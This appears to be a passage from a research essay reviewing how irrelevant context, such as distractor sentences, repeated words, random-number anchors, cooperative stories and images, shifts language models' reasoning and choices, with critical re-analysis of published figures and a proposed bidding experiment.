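For Grok-3-Beta, they give $\delta$ as 0.11 with two reasoning steps and 0.49 with five, and conclude that distractors do more harm in longer chains of reasoning. The five-step exponent doesn't fit the step accuracies. It would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between one distractor and fifteen, which is impossible because the error rate starts at 57%. It rises to 81%, which corresponds to an exponent of only 0.13. Longer chains may still be more fragile, but these exponents are weak evidence for it.

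Their remedy was to train on problems with many distractors, which they tested on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, using 30,000 training problems of up to 15 steps. On test problems of that length with distractors, step accuracy was 35.9% after training on clean problems and 78.0% after training on heavily distracting ones. On clean test problems, the two versions scored about the same, at 82.0% and 82.3%. Training with only a few distractors worked less well, giving 64.8% with distractors and 67.3% without. On problems of 16 to 22 steps with distractors, the best version reached only 18.6%, which rose to 24.2% with a search guided by a second model that scored partial solutions. The training and test distractors came from the same templates, so the model may have learned to recognise that style of distractor and might not resist a different one.

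### The fact about cats

The best-known distractor is probably "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added it to mathematics problems in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. They also tried advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings and a question such as "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They used 225 problems to test DeepSeek R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs. According to their abstract, the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. A Weights & Biases news post about the study, *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, also uses the cat fact as its example.

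Their results don't support that claim. If the numbering of the sentences is the same throughout the paper, the error rates relative to the unaltered problems were:

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings advice | 1.7× | 1.94× |
| Cat fact | 1.0× | 1.24× |
| Numerical hint | 2.0× | 1.24× |
| Any of the three | 3.0× | 2.83× |

On this reading, the cat fact had no effect on R1. A mix-up in the numbering wouldn't make the abstract correct, because no single sentence more than doubled the error rate in either model. Rajeev and colleagues also write that the numerical hint was the most effective sentence in all models, but renumbering can't make that true either, because different sentences have the highest ratio in the two columns.

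The threefold increase for R1 is a rise from 1.5% to 4.5%, and it counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. That gives the model three chances to fail. If a model makes errors on 1.5% of its attempts, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in three attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

So three attempts at the unaltered problems could have produced nearly the same result. For the smaller model, the calculation gives 8.2%, and the reported rate is 8.0%. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, which would make the actual rate for three unaltered attempts lower than the calculated one, perhaps much lower. Rajeev and colleagues don't report that rate, so we can't tell from the threefold figure how much is due to the sentences and how much to trying three times.

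The ratios for single sentences are a fairer comparison, but the counts behind them are small. An error rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is three or four errors per pass, so doubling it adds only three or four more. Rajeev and colleagues ran the problems several times, which helps, though repeated runs on the same problems are not independent. It is plausible that the numerical hint misleads R1 and that the savings advice has some effect. In one example, R1 had to find the length of a triangle's side, which is 61. It reached a contradiction after making a mistake, then settled on 175 because the problem "suggests" an answer around there. It treated the hint as information from the problem's writer, much as Han's agent is supposed to treat a card.

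### Words already seen become likelier

Part of the explanation for distraction may be a simple tendency to repeat. Niu and colleagues call it contextual entrainment: a token that has appeared in the context gets a higher score later, even if it has nothing to do with the question. They measured the change in the score $z$ of a token $t$ when a short text comes before the question:

$$\Delta_t = z_t(\text{with text}) - z_t(\text{without text})$$

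A change of $\Delta$ in a token's logit multiplies its odds against any unaffected token by $e^{\Delta}$. Putting the single word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer. This happened in all five models tested, GPT-2 XL and four versions of Llama, and false statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

Repetition alone would seldom change an answer. The distracting tokens typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the text made them 10 to 100 times likelier, or 1 in 10 at most. Entrainment should matter more when the repeated word was already a likely answer. "Hold" could be such a word, since it is both a posture on Han's tarot cards and an order that an army can receive. But the agent's list of legal orders already includes the possible moves and holds, and Niu and colleagues measured the effect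 of a word appearing in the context at all, not of mentioning it again. Chan also found no link between the spread's posture and Han's orders, which gives no sign of a strong effect.

Related text can even help. When asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football". When the prompt was preceded by a sentence about the primary language of Russia, the model favoured "Spanish". The added sentence made clear that the answer should be the name of a language, though it didn't contain the answer itself.

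In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted a power law, $E(N) = aN^b$, to the score change for a model of size $N$. Their example question is about the capital of Germany.

| Text before the question | Exponent *b* | Score change, smallest model | Score change, largest model |
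|---|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.33 | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related: "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | −0.14 | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Unrelated: "The water is warm." | +0.09 | – | – |
| Random word: "Calculator." | +0.22 | 0.82 | 1.97 |

Larger models were better at resisting false claims but more likely to copy random words. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the context and at filtering out what conflicts with stored knowledge. A random word contains no claim, so there is nothing to filter. Even in the largest model, though, the random word had a smaller effect than the related or false sentence. The pattern also appeared in a second model family, Pythia, but both families are old, so extending these curves to a model like Claude Opus 4.6 would be risky.

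Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied whole sentences in 26 newer models. In most of their tests, the tendency to repeat a sentence from the context fell slightly as models grew. For false sentences it rose slightly, the reverse of what Kukreja and colleagues found for single words. The probability of sentences on a similar topic that were not in the context increased more in larger models. Liu and Chu conclude that small models respond more to the words themselves and large models more to topic and style. If this carries over to agents, a hexagram's theme may affect a large model more than its exact vocabulary does.

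They also found an effect on opinions. Six models answered survey questions, such as how important family is, after reading an opinion about something else, such as a preference for neighbours who share one's customs. The models kept their original position 8.7 percentage points more often when the unrelated opinion leaned the same way (positive or negative) than when it leaned the other way. This held for both positive and negative answers. The opinions came from only five survey items, so the size of the effect could differ with other items. Still, this test is closer to Han's situation than a test with a wrong capital city, because the questions have no correct answer and the added text expresses an attitude.

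There is causal evidence that entrainment comes from specific attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Niu and colleagues found that switching off 3% to 10% of the heads greatly reduced entrainment. These heads mostly differed from one kind of fact to another, and *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) points out that preventing entrainment might then require a separate search for each kind. Liu and Chu found a set of heads, 2% to 4% of the total, that many kinds of fact share. Switching these off roughly halved entrainment, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Chan couldn't have tried this with Han's agent, because Claude's users can't access the model's internals.

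### Less checking or more writing

Entrainment acts on the choice of each word, but irrelevant text can also change how long a model reasons. When Rodionov and colleagues put Shakespeare in front of a problem, models stopped checking their work sooner. The subject of the added text made little difference there. On olympiad problems, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy was 73.8% with no added text, 64.0% after Shakespeare, and 63.5% after mathematical lemmas and proofs that were on the right topic but not chosen to help with the particular problem. Both kinds of added text cut the length of its reasoning by more than half.

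The model's reported confidence may be part of the reason. Rodionov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rate nearly finished reasoning that it had written without any added text. With the reasoning held fixed, it gave the highest rating 62% of the time when the prompt held only the problem, 68% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare in front, and 90% with 16,000. A short oracle reading is about 128 tokens long, so any such effect on Han's agent would probably be small.

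Rajeev and colleagues instead report longer responses. With one of their sentences added, 28% of R1's responses were more than 1.5 times as long as its response to the original problem, and 16% were more than twice as long. Some of this must be noise, since response length varies between runs of the same prompt. They give no figure for repeated runs without an added sentence.

The two results may both be right, because some distractors are easier to dismiss than others. Rodionov and colleagues labelled the plays as "old data" and chose them so that a model could dismiss them quickly. In the traces they examined, Qwen3-32B did so, in two cases after briefly considering whether the problem came from *Coriolanus*. "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" is harder to dismiss because it is about the answer, and a model may use many tokens reconciling it with its own result. This doesn't explain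 why R1's response to one problem doubled from 5,602 to 11,291 tokens after the savings advice, which is easy to recognise as irrelevant. The distractors also differ in length and position. The plays filled 64,000 tokens before the problem, whereas the savings advice is a single sentence after it.

Han's agent reasoned at greater length when it had a reading to interpret, but it could still have checked the board less. It might write several sentences about the Three of Swords and fewer about whether Qin can reach Zheng, and the total length wouldn't show the drop. Counting the sentences that examine threats on the board, with and without a reading, would show whether this happens.

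Asking for more effort did not restore the lost reasoning in the Shakespeare experiment. When told to reason as thoroughly as possible, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more both with and without the plays, so the plays still cut its reasoning in half. Making a model check its work again helped somewhat more. Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again." to the reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had written after the plays. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the context, and to 71.8% when the experimenters removed them before the check. The model had scored 72.7% without any added text.

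## Random numbers as anchors

DeepSeek R1 adopted 175 as its answer because a mathematics problem had hinted at it. Anchoring is usually weaker and moves an estimate only part of the way towards a number seen earlier. If Han's agent had to guess how many armies Qin could send to Zheng, any number in its hexagram or tarot spread could affect the guess.

The classic experiment comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. According to Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, the median estimate was 25% after the wheel showed 10 and 45% after it showed 65. The anchoring index expresses this pull as a fraction of the distance between the two anchors:

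$$AI = \frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}} = \frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} = \frac{20}{55} \approx 0.36$$

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the groups' estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. Both groups read a number and a question about it, so the index excludes any effect of the extra text that doesn't depend on the number.

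### When a number deserves weight

A high index isn't always a mistake. Suppose an agent has its own estimate of a quantity and also hears a number from someone else. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the other number the weight

$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{other}}^2}$$

where the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of the two errors. An ideal reasoner's anchoring index equals this weight. It is 0.5 when the other source is as reliable as the agent itself, and close to 1 when the agent knows almost nothing. A number from a wheel has no connection with the answer, so its proper weight is 0.

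Many experiments fall between these cases because they don't state where the number came from. If someone asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, a model can reasonably treat 2,500 as a hint, since the person may have chosen it because it is near the truth. Moving the estimate towards the number is clearly an error only if the context shows that the number is random.

A hexagram's number is as random as the wheel's, but the MANDATE encourages the agent to treat the whole reading as if it came from an informed source.

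### Expert predictions and earlier scores

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 62 questions from a forecasting game, on topics such as share prices and the weather. The models answered each question 30 times with a basic hint, such as last Sunday's temperature, and again with a low or a high number added. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who answered the same questions.

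None of the added numbers was random. Some were facts, such as a share's lowest and highest price in the previous week. Others were predictions by named players, and these had the strongest effect. On the 12 questions with such predictions, the gap between GPT-4's answers averaged about 88% of the gap between the predictions. That may be too much weight to give a stranger's prediction, but there is some reason to use it when the model has little other information, as with next Sunday's weather.

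Lou and Sun tried four remedies on these questions: reasoning step by step, stating general principles before answering, reflecting on the answer, and ignoring the prediction. None worked reliably. With the instruction to ignore the prediction, GPT-4's average gap was practically unchanged at 89%, and GPT-4o's rose from 78% to 88%. The wording may have contributed, since the instruction described the prediction as an expert's answer.

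Showing both predictions together seemed to work better. On eight of the 12 questions, the two predictions lay on either side of GPT-4's unaided answer, and when shown both, it answered close to that value. However, the model may just have been averaging the two. On one of the other questions, its unaided answer was 234,700. It answered about 522,600 and 381,500 when it reasoned from one prediction at a time, and 453,500 with both, which is almost exactly halfway between. If the model was averaging, adding a second number helps only when the two errors happen to cancel, and nobody can arrange that with random draws.

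Models that grade other models' work are also sensitive to earlier scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of the eight models tested gave lower scores when shown information that included a previous score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, 0.71 points. Part of the effect also appeared when the prompt only framed the task as a revision, so the number alone doesn't fully explain the drop. An earlier score is also legitimate evidence about quality, at least if the earlier judge was competent.

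### Slot machines and roulette wheels

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested numbers with a visibly random source in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. They put a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before each of 40 questions, such as how many kilograms a pelican weighs. For another 60 questions, they first asked the model whether the answer was higher or lower than a number whose origin the prompt didn't explain. They asked most models each question 100 times per condition. The table shows the percentage of questions on which they counted each model as anchored.

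| Model | Higher-or-lower question | Random number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 33.3 | 5.0 |

All but the smallest of these models responded less often to the random numbers, as they should, but the two columns use different criteria. In the first, a question counted if the difference was statistically significant and the anchoring index was above 0.4. In the second, it counted if the answers with and without the slot machine differed significantly and by more than 20% on average, in either direction. If the sentence about 114 made a model guess a lower weight for pelicans, that would count as anchoring too. The second column therefore measures distraction by a sentence containing a number, and the true rate of anchoring may well be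 lower.

Huang and colleagues also looked for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B, using ten questions on which the model had been anchored. They used activation patching, which disrupts the model's internal state, restores parts of it, and measures how much each restored part brings back the original output. The anchor's tokens mattered only in the first half of the model's 32 layers. Huang and colleagues therefore call the effect "shallow", which describes where it occurs in the network, not its size.

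Valencia-Clavijo stayed closer to the original experiment. The prompts said, for example, that a roulette wheel had landed on 10, asked whether some group's share of UN countries was larger or smaller than 10, and requested a best guess. Instead of collecting answers, Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability that the model assigned to each possible answer from 0% to 100%, scaled these probabilities to add up to 1, and took the expected value:

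$$EV = \sum_{i=0}^{100} i\,p_i$$

The shift is the difference between the expected values after the high and low numbers. Measuring it can reveal changes that don't appear in single answers. Suppose a model answers 30 with probability 0.70 and 40 with probability 0.30 after a low number, and that a high number changes these probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45. The most likely answer is 30 both times, so comparing only the top answers shows no effect. Sampling would require about 160 answers per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the probabilities, we can calculate directly that the expected value rises from 33 to 34.5. Lou and Sun's results suggest that this situation is common. In 78 of 108 cases without an added anchor, GPT-4 or GPT-4o gave virtually the same number all 30 times, even at a temperature of 0.8. When one answer is so probable, a weak anchoring effect would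 seldom be visible in sampled answers.

Valencia-Clavijo tested six open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, on five questions with two pairs of anchors each. Answers shifted towards the anchor in 58 of the 60 comparisons, and both exceptions came from Llama-2-7B. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical model's answers shifted by about 7 percentage points, or an index of 0.13. The size of the shift varied widely, with Phi-2's answers moving by 1.5 points on the share of South American countries and Llama-2-7B's by 53 points on the share of EU members, nearly the full 55 points between the anchors.

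The consistent direction is good evidence that a number can pull a model's estimate even when the model is told that the number came from a wheel. But the prompts also asked whether the answer was larger or smaller than that number, so the results don't separate the effect of a random number from the hint that such a question gives. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The method requires access to the probabilities of complete answers, which many commercial models don't offer. It is also harder to apply to a model that reasons before it answers, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it has just written.

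### The same number from two sources

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer models and varied only the number's stated source. For each of 50 factual questions, the anchors were the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5, so a true value of 100 gave anchors of 150 and 67. The prompt attributed the number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference. Because the quantities differed so much in scale, Jhang calculated the index from logarithms:

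$$AI_{\log} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

Qwen3-8B practically copied the anchor even when it was labeled as random. Its index was 0.946, which means its estimates after the high number were about 2.15 times those after the low number, while the anchors differed by a factor of 2.25. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, so its estimates differed by about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices, and the tests on Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b detected no anchoring by random numbers.

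A model that knows the answer to a question doesn't need to estimate it. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of the answers in a preliminary screening that Jhang dropped the anchoring tests planned for them. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that confidently wrong models could resist anchors, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were right. Confidence may therefore protect a model more than accuracy does. An agent deciding how much to bid has no memorised answer, so results from factual questions probably overstate its resistance to anchors.

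Another of Jhang's experiments is closer to an oracle's advice, although it involves no anchor. Models judged which of two options was better for a person in an everyday decision. In some prompts, one option was labelled the status quo or the default, and the models were told that the label had been assigned at random. In others, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended an option. The advice moved the judgements by more than 5 percentage points in every model, but no test confirmed an effect of the random labels. Current models seem able to discount a random label when they are told it is random. Chan's prompt disclosed the use of yarrow stalks but then asked for the hexagram's counsel, and Jhang didn't test that combination.

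### Does reasoning help?

Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning weakens anchoring, but their comparison is weak evidence for this. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was anchored on 19 of the 60 higher-or-lower questions and GPT-4o on 22. With random numbers, R1 was anchored more often (6 of 40 questions) than GPT-4o (5 of 39). The two models also differ in many ways besides reasoning. When Huang and colleagues had two smaller models set a standard for their thinking before answering, Llama-3.1-8B was anchored less often overall (24.7% of questions, down from 34.7%). But the share of random-number questions on which the models were anchored rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen2.5-7B.

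*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) made a better-controlled comparison by varying how much the same model could reason. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 decision problems covering six biases. The five anchoring problems came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), where the model estimates a quantity either directly or after comparing it with a given number. Of the six biases, only anchoring ran in the same direction as in humans. More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias across the 30 problems in any model. However, GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 reasoning tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, so for that model the experiment only compares a little reasoning with none.

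An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering did seem to help. It lowered anchoring on all five problems, though five problems are too few to be conclusive (p = 0.057). The result is slightly surprising, because words already in the context tend to become more likely to appear again. Perhaps writing the number separately makes it easier to recognise as part of the question.

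Asking for several estimates is less dependable. When Jhang had models give five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers fell from 0.946 to 0.338, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.039 to 0.197. A developer would have to test this remedy on the model she uses.

### Bids, prices and troop counts

Negotiation is the closest this research comes to strategic choice. Jhang cites Takenami and colleagues (2025), who simulated price negotiations between models and found less anchoring in reasoning models. But an opening offer, unlike a randomly drawn Seven of Cups, gives the buyer information about the seller. A seller is unlikely to open below the lowest price she would accept, so a buyer can infer from an opening of 70 that she would take 70 or less, whereas after an opening of 110 she might still need 100. A sensible buyer therefore offers less after the lower opening,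 which produces a positive anchoring index without any bias.

None of these experiments tests whether a hexagram's or card's number shifts a bid, a price or a troop count. Chan's game was not suited to testing this, because Han's orders name territories and contain no amounts.

A test could have an agent bid between 0 and 100 coins for a supply centre in each of 40 positions. The prompt would include the same passage from an invented oracle each time, headed "Slip 8" in some runs and "Slip 58" in others. The oracle should be invented because each real hexagram's number is tied to its meaning, and a model trained on the I Ching might detect the mismatch if "Conflict" became Hexagram 58. Further runs would attribute the 8 or the 58 to a random-number generator, or to a trader who knows the region. Each version would be run with and without an instruction to interpret the text.

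The experimenter should compare bids after the high slip directly with bids after the low one, because the slips' effects could cancel out in the average bid. Suppose bids in the same position have a standard deviation of 15 coins and the anchoring index is 0.1, so the two slips produce bids 5 coins apart. With eight runs per slip in each position, 640 in all, the standard error of the average difference would be about 1.2 coins, or 1.4 if the true effect varied between positions with a standard deviation of 5 coins. The experiment would therefore very probably detect the 5-coin difference.

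How much an anchor would hurt the agent depends on how far it moves the bid. If the centre is worth 80 coins and the only rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a bid of *b* earns (80 − *b*) × *b*/100 on average. The best bid is 40, which earns 16. Bidding 45 loses the agent only a quarter of a coin on average, while bidding 60 loses it 4, because the loss grows with the square of the error.

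Comparing the sources would help explain any effect. If the slip and the random-number generator moved the bids equally, the number alone could explain the effect. If the slip moved them more, and especially if it did so only with the instruction to interpret, the agent would be relying on a random number somewhat as it relies on the trader.

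## Stories and moods placed before a choice

An oracle reading contains some numbers but is mostly text, whose theme or mood may prime the agent. For example, a short poem about betrayal might make Han's agent hold at Zheng more often.

Framing and instructions can have effects that look similar to priming. Framing changes how the choice is described. An agent may act differently if the prompt calls a move into Luoyang a "liberation" rather than an "invasion", even though the order and its consequences are the same. An instruction tells the agent what to do or tells it to use the text. An experimenter can isolate priming only if the description of the choice stays the same and nothing in the prompt tells the agent that the earlier text should matter.

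Psychologists have learned to be careful with claims about priming. Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported in 1996 that students walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences that contained words about old age. Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with automatic timing and found no slowing. In a second experiment, they found it only when the people running the sessions expected it. A language model can't observe an experimenter's behaviour, but the prompt can often reveal what the experimenter expects.

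### Bedtime stories and a shared pot

Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, had copies of the model Llama 3.1 70B play a public goods game. In each of five rounds, every player receives 10 tokens and chooses how many, *t*, to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the *N* players, so a player's payoff for the round is

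$$\pi = 10 - t + \frac{1.5 \sum_i t_i}{N}$$

If all four players contribute everything, each earns 15 tokens. If one keeps its 10 tokens while the others contribute everything, it earns 10 + 1.5 × 30/4 = 21.25, and the other three earn 11.25 each. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 10. The group does best when all contribute, but each contributed token returns only 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it.

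Großmann and colleagues gave each agent the rules and, except in one control, a text at the start. Eight of the texts were summaries of stories about cooperation, averaging 262 tokens. The four controls were no text, an instruction to maximise one's own reward, and two nonsense stories. For each of these twelve conditions, they ran 100 games with four agents in the same condition. They repeated the test with a player that never contributed in place of the fourth agent, and then ran mixed groups in which each agent was assigned one of the twelve conditions at random.

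| What the agents read | Tokens contributed, same text for all | Tokens contributed by the other three when one player gives nothing | Five-round payoff in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 49% | 73.8 |
| Instruction to maximise own reward | 48% | 50% | 90.9 |
| Nonsense stories | 66% and 72% | 60% and 60% | 70.7 and 68.4 |
| Cooperative stories | 71% to 96% | 55% to 72% | 63.6 to 68.2 |

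Sampling noise can't explain the large differences in the first column, such as the rise from 55% to 96%. Without a text, contributions varied between games with a standard deviation of 6 points, so an average over 100 games has a standard error of only 0.6 points.

The sentence that introduced each story is a problem because it told the agent that its behaviour "is influenced by" a bedtime story its mother had read to it every night. The agent could work out how someone raised on a tale about teamwork would play, and then play that way, without being susceptible to the theme itself. This is close to assigning a persona, and Großmann and colleagues don't interpret their results as human-like priming.

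*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 social simulations with language models, allows experimenters to give an agent a cue but not to tell the agent to heed it. In a study of anchoring, for example, the prompt may include a number but not the instruction "pay attention to this item". The audit also had six recent models guess the purpose of each simulation from its instructions alone. They were right 65% of the time overall and about 91% of the time for public goods and similar games. A model that recognises a test of cooperation can probably also guess why it has been given a story about teamwork, even if the prompt doesn't tell it to heed the story.

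The nonsense stories are the part of the experiment most relevant to random text. Compared with no text, the two stories raised contributions by 11 and 17 points. The cooperative stories raised them by 31 points on average, so the nonsense stories had, on average, nearly half as large an effect. One cooperative story, the *Odyssey*, did no better than the more effective nonsense story. Großmann and colleagues write that the nonsense stories lowered collaboration, but this is true only in comparison with the cooperative stories.

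Either the nonsense stories or the introduction made this model more generous. The introduction mentions a mother and a nightly ritual, which might be enough to suggest a warm character. Großmann and colleagues didn't test the stories without the introduction, so we can't tell which was responsible. The theme does seem to add something, because cooperative stories scored 17 points higher than nonsense stories on average. In preliminary tests, agents given stories about self-care also played much as they did when told to maximise their own reward.

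But that advantage disappeared when one player never contributed. The other three then gave 61% on average after a cooperative story and 60% after nonsense. Within five rounds, events in the game apparently outweighed the story's theme. Han's agent also sees how its neighbours behave, so the theme of a reading may matter less in a game than in a single, isolated choice.

Großmann and colleagues say that the effect of the stories reversed in mixed groups and that collaboration declined, but these results need careful interpretation. Agents told to maximise their own reward earned the most in mixed groups, 90.9 tokens. They would have earned about 62 in groups of their own kind, because few of them contributed much. Agents given the most cooperative story earned 63.6 tokens in mixed groups and about 74 in groups of their own kind.

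These payoffs could arise even if the stories affected behaviour just as they did in same-text groups. Over five rounds, the average payoff in a group is 50 + 25*c*, where *c* is the share of all tokens contributed. The twelve payoffs average 69.4, which gives a *c* of 0.77 if each text came up equally often, close to the average of 0.78 across the twelve same-text groups. So agents in mixed groups seem to have contributed about as much overall, but the selfish ones kept more of the proceeds, which follows from the payoff formula.

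### A game called "Teamwork"

In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) also studied a public goods game, using the small model gpt-4o-mini. They call two of their manipulations priming, but only one fits the definition.

In the first, some agents' private biographies called the game the "Teamwork Game" and others' called it the "Taxation Game". The first group contributed more than 60% of its money and the second less than 40%. People in an earlier experiment with the same two names gave 60% and 40%. This is framing, because the name describes the choice the agent is about to make and can make paying the same sum sound like a different act.

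The second manipulation is priming. In some biographies, the agent had read the phrases "we are family", "mine is also yours" and "caring for each other" before the game. Others listed phrases such as "I want to profit" and "making a deal". Contributions averaged about 65% after the first set and 30% after the second. The agents had no instruction to use the phrases, so this is better evidence for priming than the bedtime stories.

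The experiment still has weaknesses. "Mine is also yours" is nearly a recommendation to contribute. A model may also treat anything in its biography as a description of its character, even a phrase the agent is only said to have read. There was no group without phrases, but agents in a separate test of the same game gave about 35%, which suggests that the generous phrases caused most of the gap. The agents named Alice and Bob always received those phrases, while Casey and David, who played later, always received the others. The experiment therefore can't rule out an effect of names or playing order, although 35 points would be a large effect for either.

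Sreedhar and colleagues then tested whether the effect of the game's name lasts. From the first round to the fifth, contributions in the "Teamwork" group fell from 75% to 55% and those in the "Taxation" group rose from 30% to 45%, shrinking the gap from 45 points to 10. Both groups played in the same games and heard the payoffs after each round, so they may have adjusted to each other.

*The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) gave agents decisions with the same structure but different stories around them. The story affected the agents' actions more than their assigned personas did, and it still did when instructions mandated how often to take each action. The Warring States setting in Chan's game is also a story of this kind, but every condition had it, so it can't explain differences between the prompts.

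An oracle reading can start as a prime and become a frame. If an agent follows the MANDATE by calling its position a "conflict" in which it must stop halfway, it has redescribed its own choice, and that description is in its context when it gives its orders.

### Images that the prompt doesn't mention

A cleaner test of priming used models that read images as well as text. In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, Ong (2026) showed generated pictures of kind or selfish behaviour to six models and had them choose whether to cooperate or defect in a reworded Prisoner's Dilemma. The pictures had nothing to do with the game, and the prompt didn't tell the models to use them. Each model played 200 rounds per picture, with 30 pictures of each type. The table shows how often the models defected.

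| Model | No image | Kind images | Selfish images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 40% | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 37% | 63.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 86% | 79.4% | 79.5% |

Selfish images led to more defection than kind ones in five of the six models, though by 10 points at most. Llama 3.2 showed no difference. In Pixtral, the presence of any image mattered more than its theme. Kind images raised its defection rate by 26 points, the opposite of what their content would suggest, and selfish images raised it by 36. An experimenter who compared only selfish images with no image would have attributed the whole 36-point rise to selfishness. Comparing a tarot spread only with no spread could lead to the same mistake.

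Ong also tried to remove the effect. Starting the prompt with "Ignoring the image," clearly reduced the gap only in GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning worked better in the two susceptible models that Ong tested with it, shrinking the gap from about 8 points to 2 in Qwen and from 9 to 1 in Pixtral. But reasoning also raised Qwen's defection rate to between 57% and 60%, whichever type of image it was given, which was a larger change than the images had caused.

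Han's agent reasons before every order, so an incidental theme may have little influence on it. With the MANDATE, however, much of that reasoning is about the theme, so it may not reduce the theme's influence.

### Anxious answers and anxious actions

Early research on mood mostly measured models' self-reports. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, gave models an anxiety questionnaire after a passage of about 100 words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the passages, some about things that made them anxious and others about neutral facts. All six models that gave consistent answers to the questionnaire scored higher for anxiety after the anxious passages than after the neutral ones.

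The models also answered ambiguous questions about people. In one, a grandfather and a grandson were trying to book a cab on a phone, and the model was asked who was uncomfortable using it. The text didn't include the answer, so naming either person counted as biased. Compared with no passage, anxious passages multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 and neutral passages by about 2.0. Both figures come from a regression that also included the anxiety score, in which a higher score went with slightly more bias (p = 0.02). Most of the change therefore came from having a passage before the question, and the anxious content added a little at most.

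In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a different questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. The model averaged 30.8 without any added text, 67.8 after stories of trauma such as an ambush or a natural disaster, and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the story. Neutral text raised the score less than any of the trauma stories did.

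This is a very large change, but only in questionnaire answers. The stories were first-person accounts of about 300 words, each placed directly before a statement such as "I am tense". A model that continues the text sensibly will answer as the narrator would, which requires understanding the story but no lasting change in how the model makes decisions. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor for these scores and didn't test any actions.

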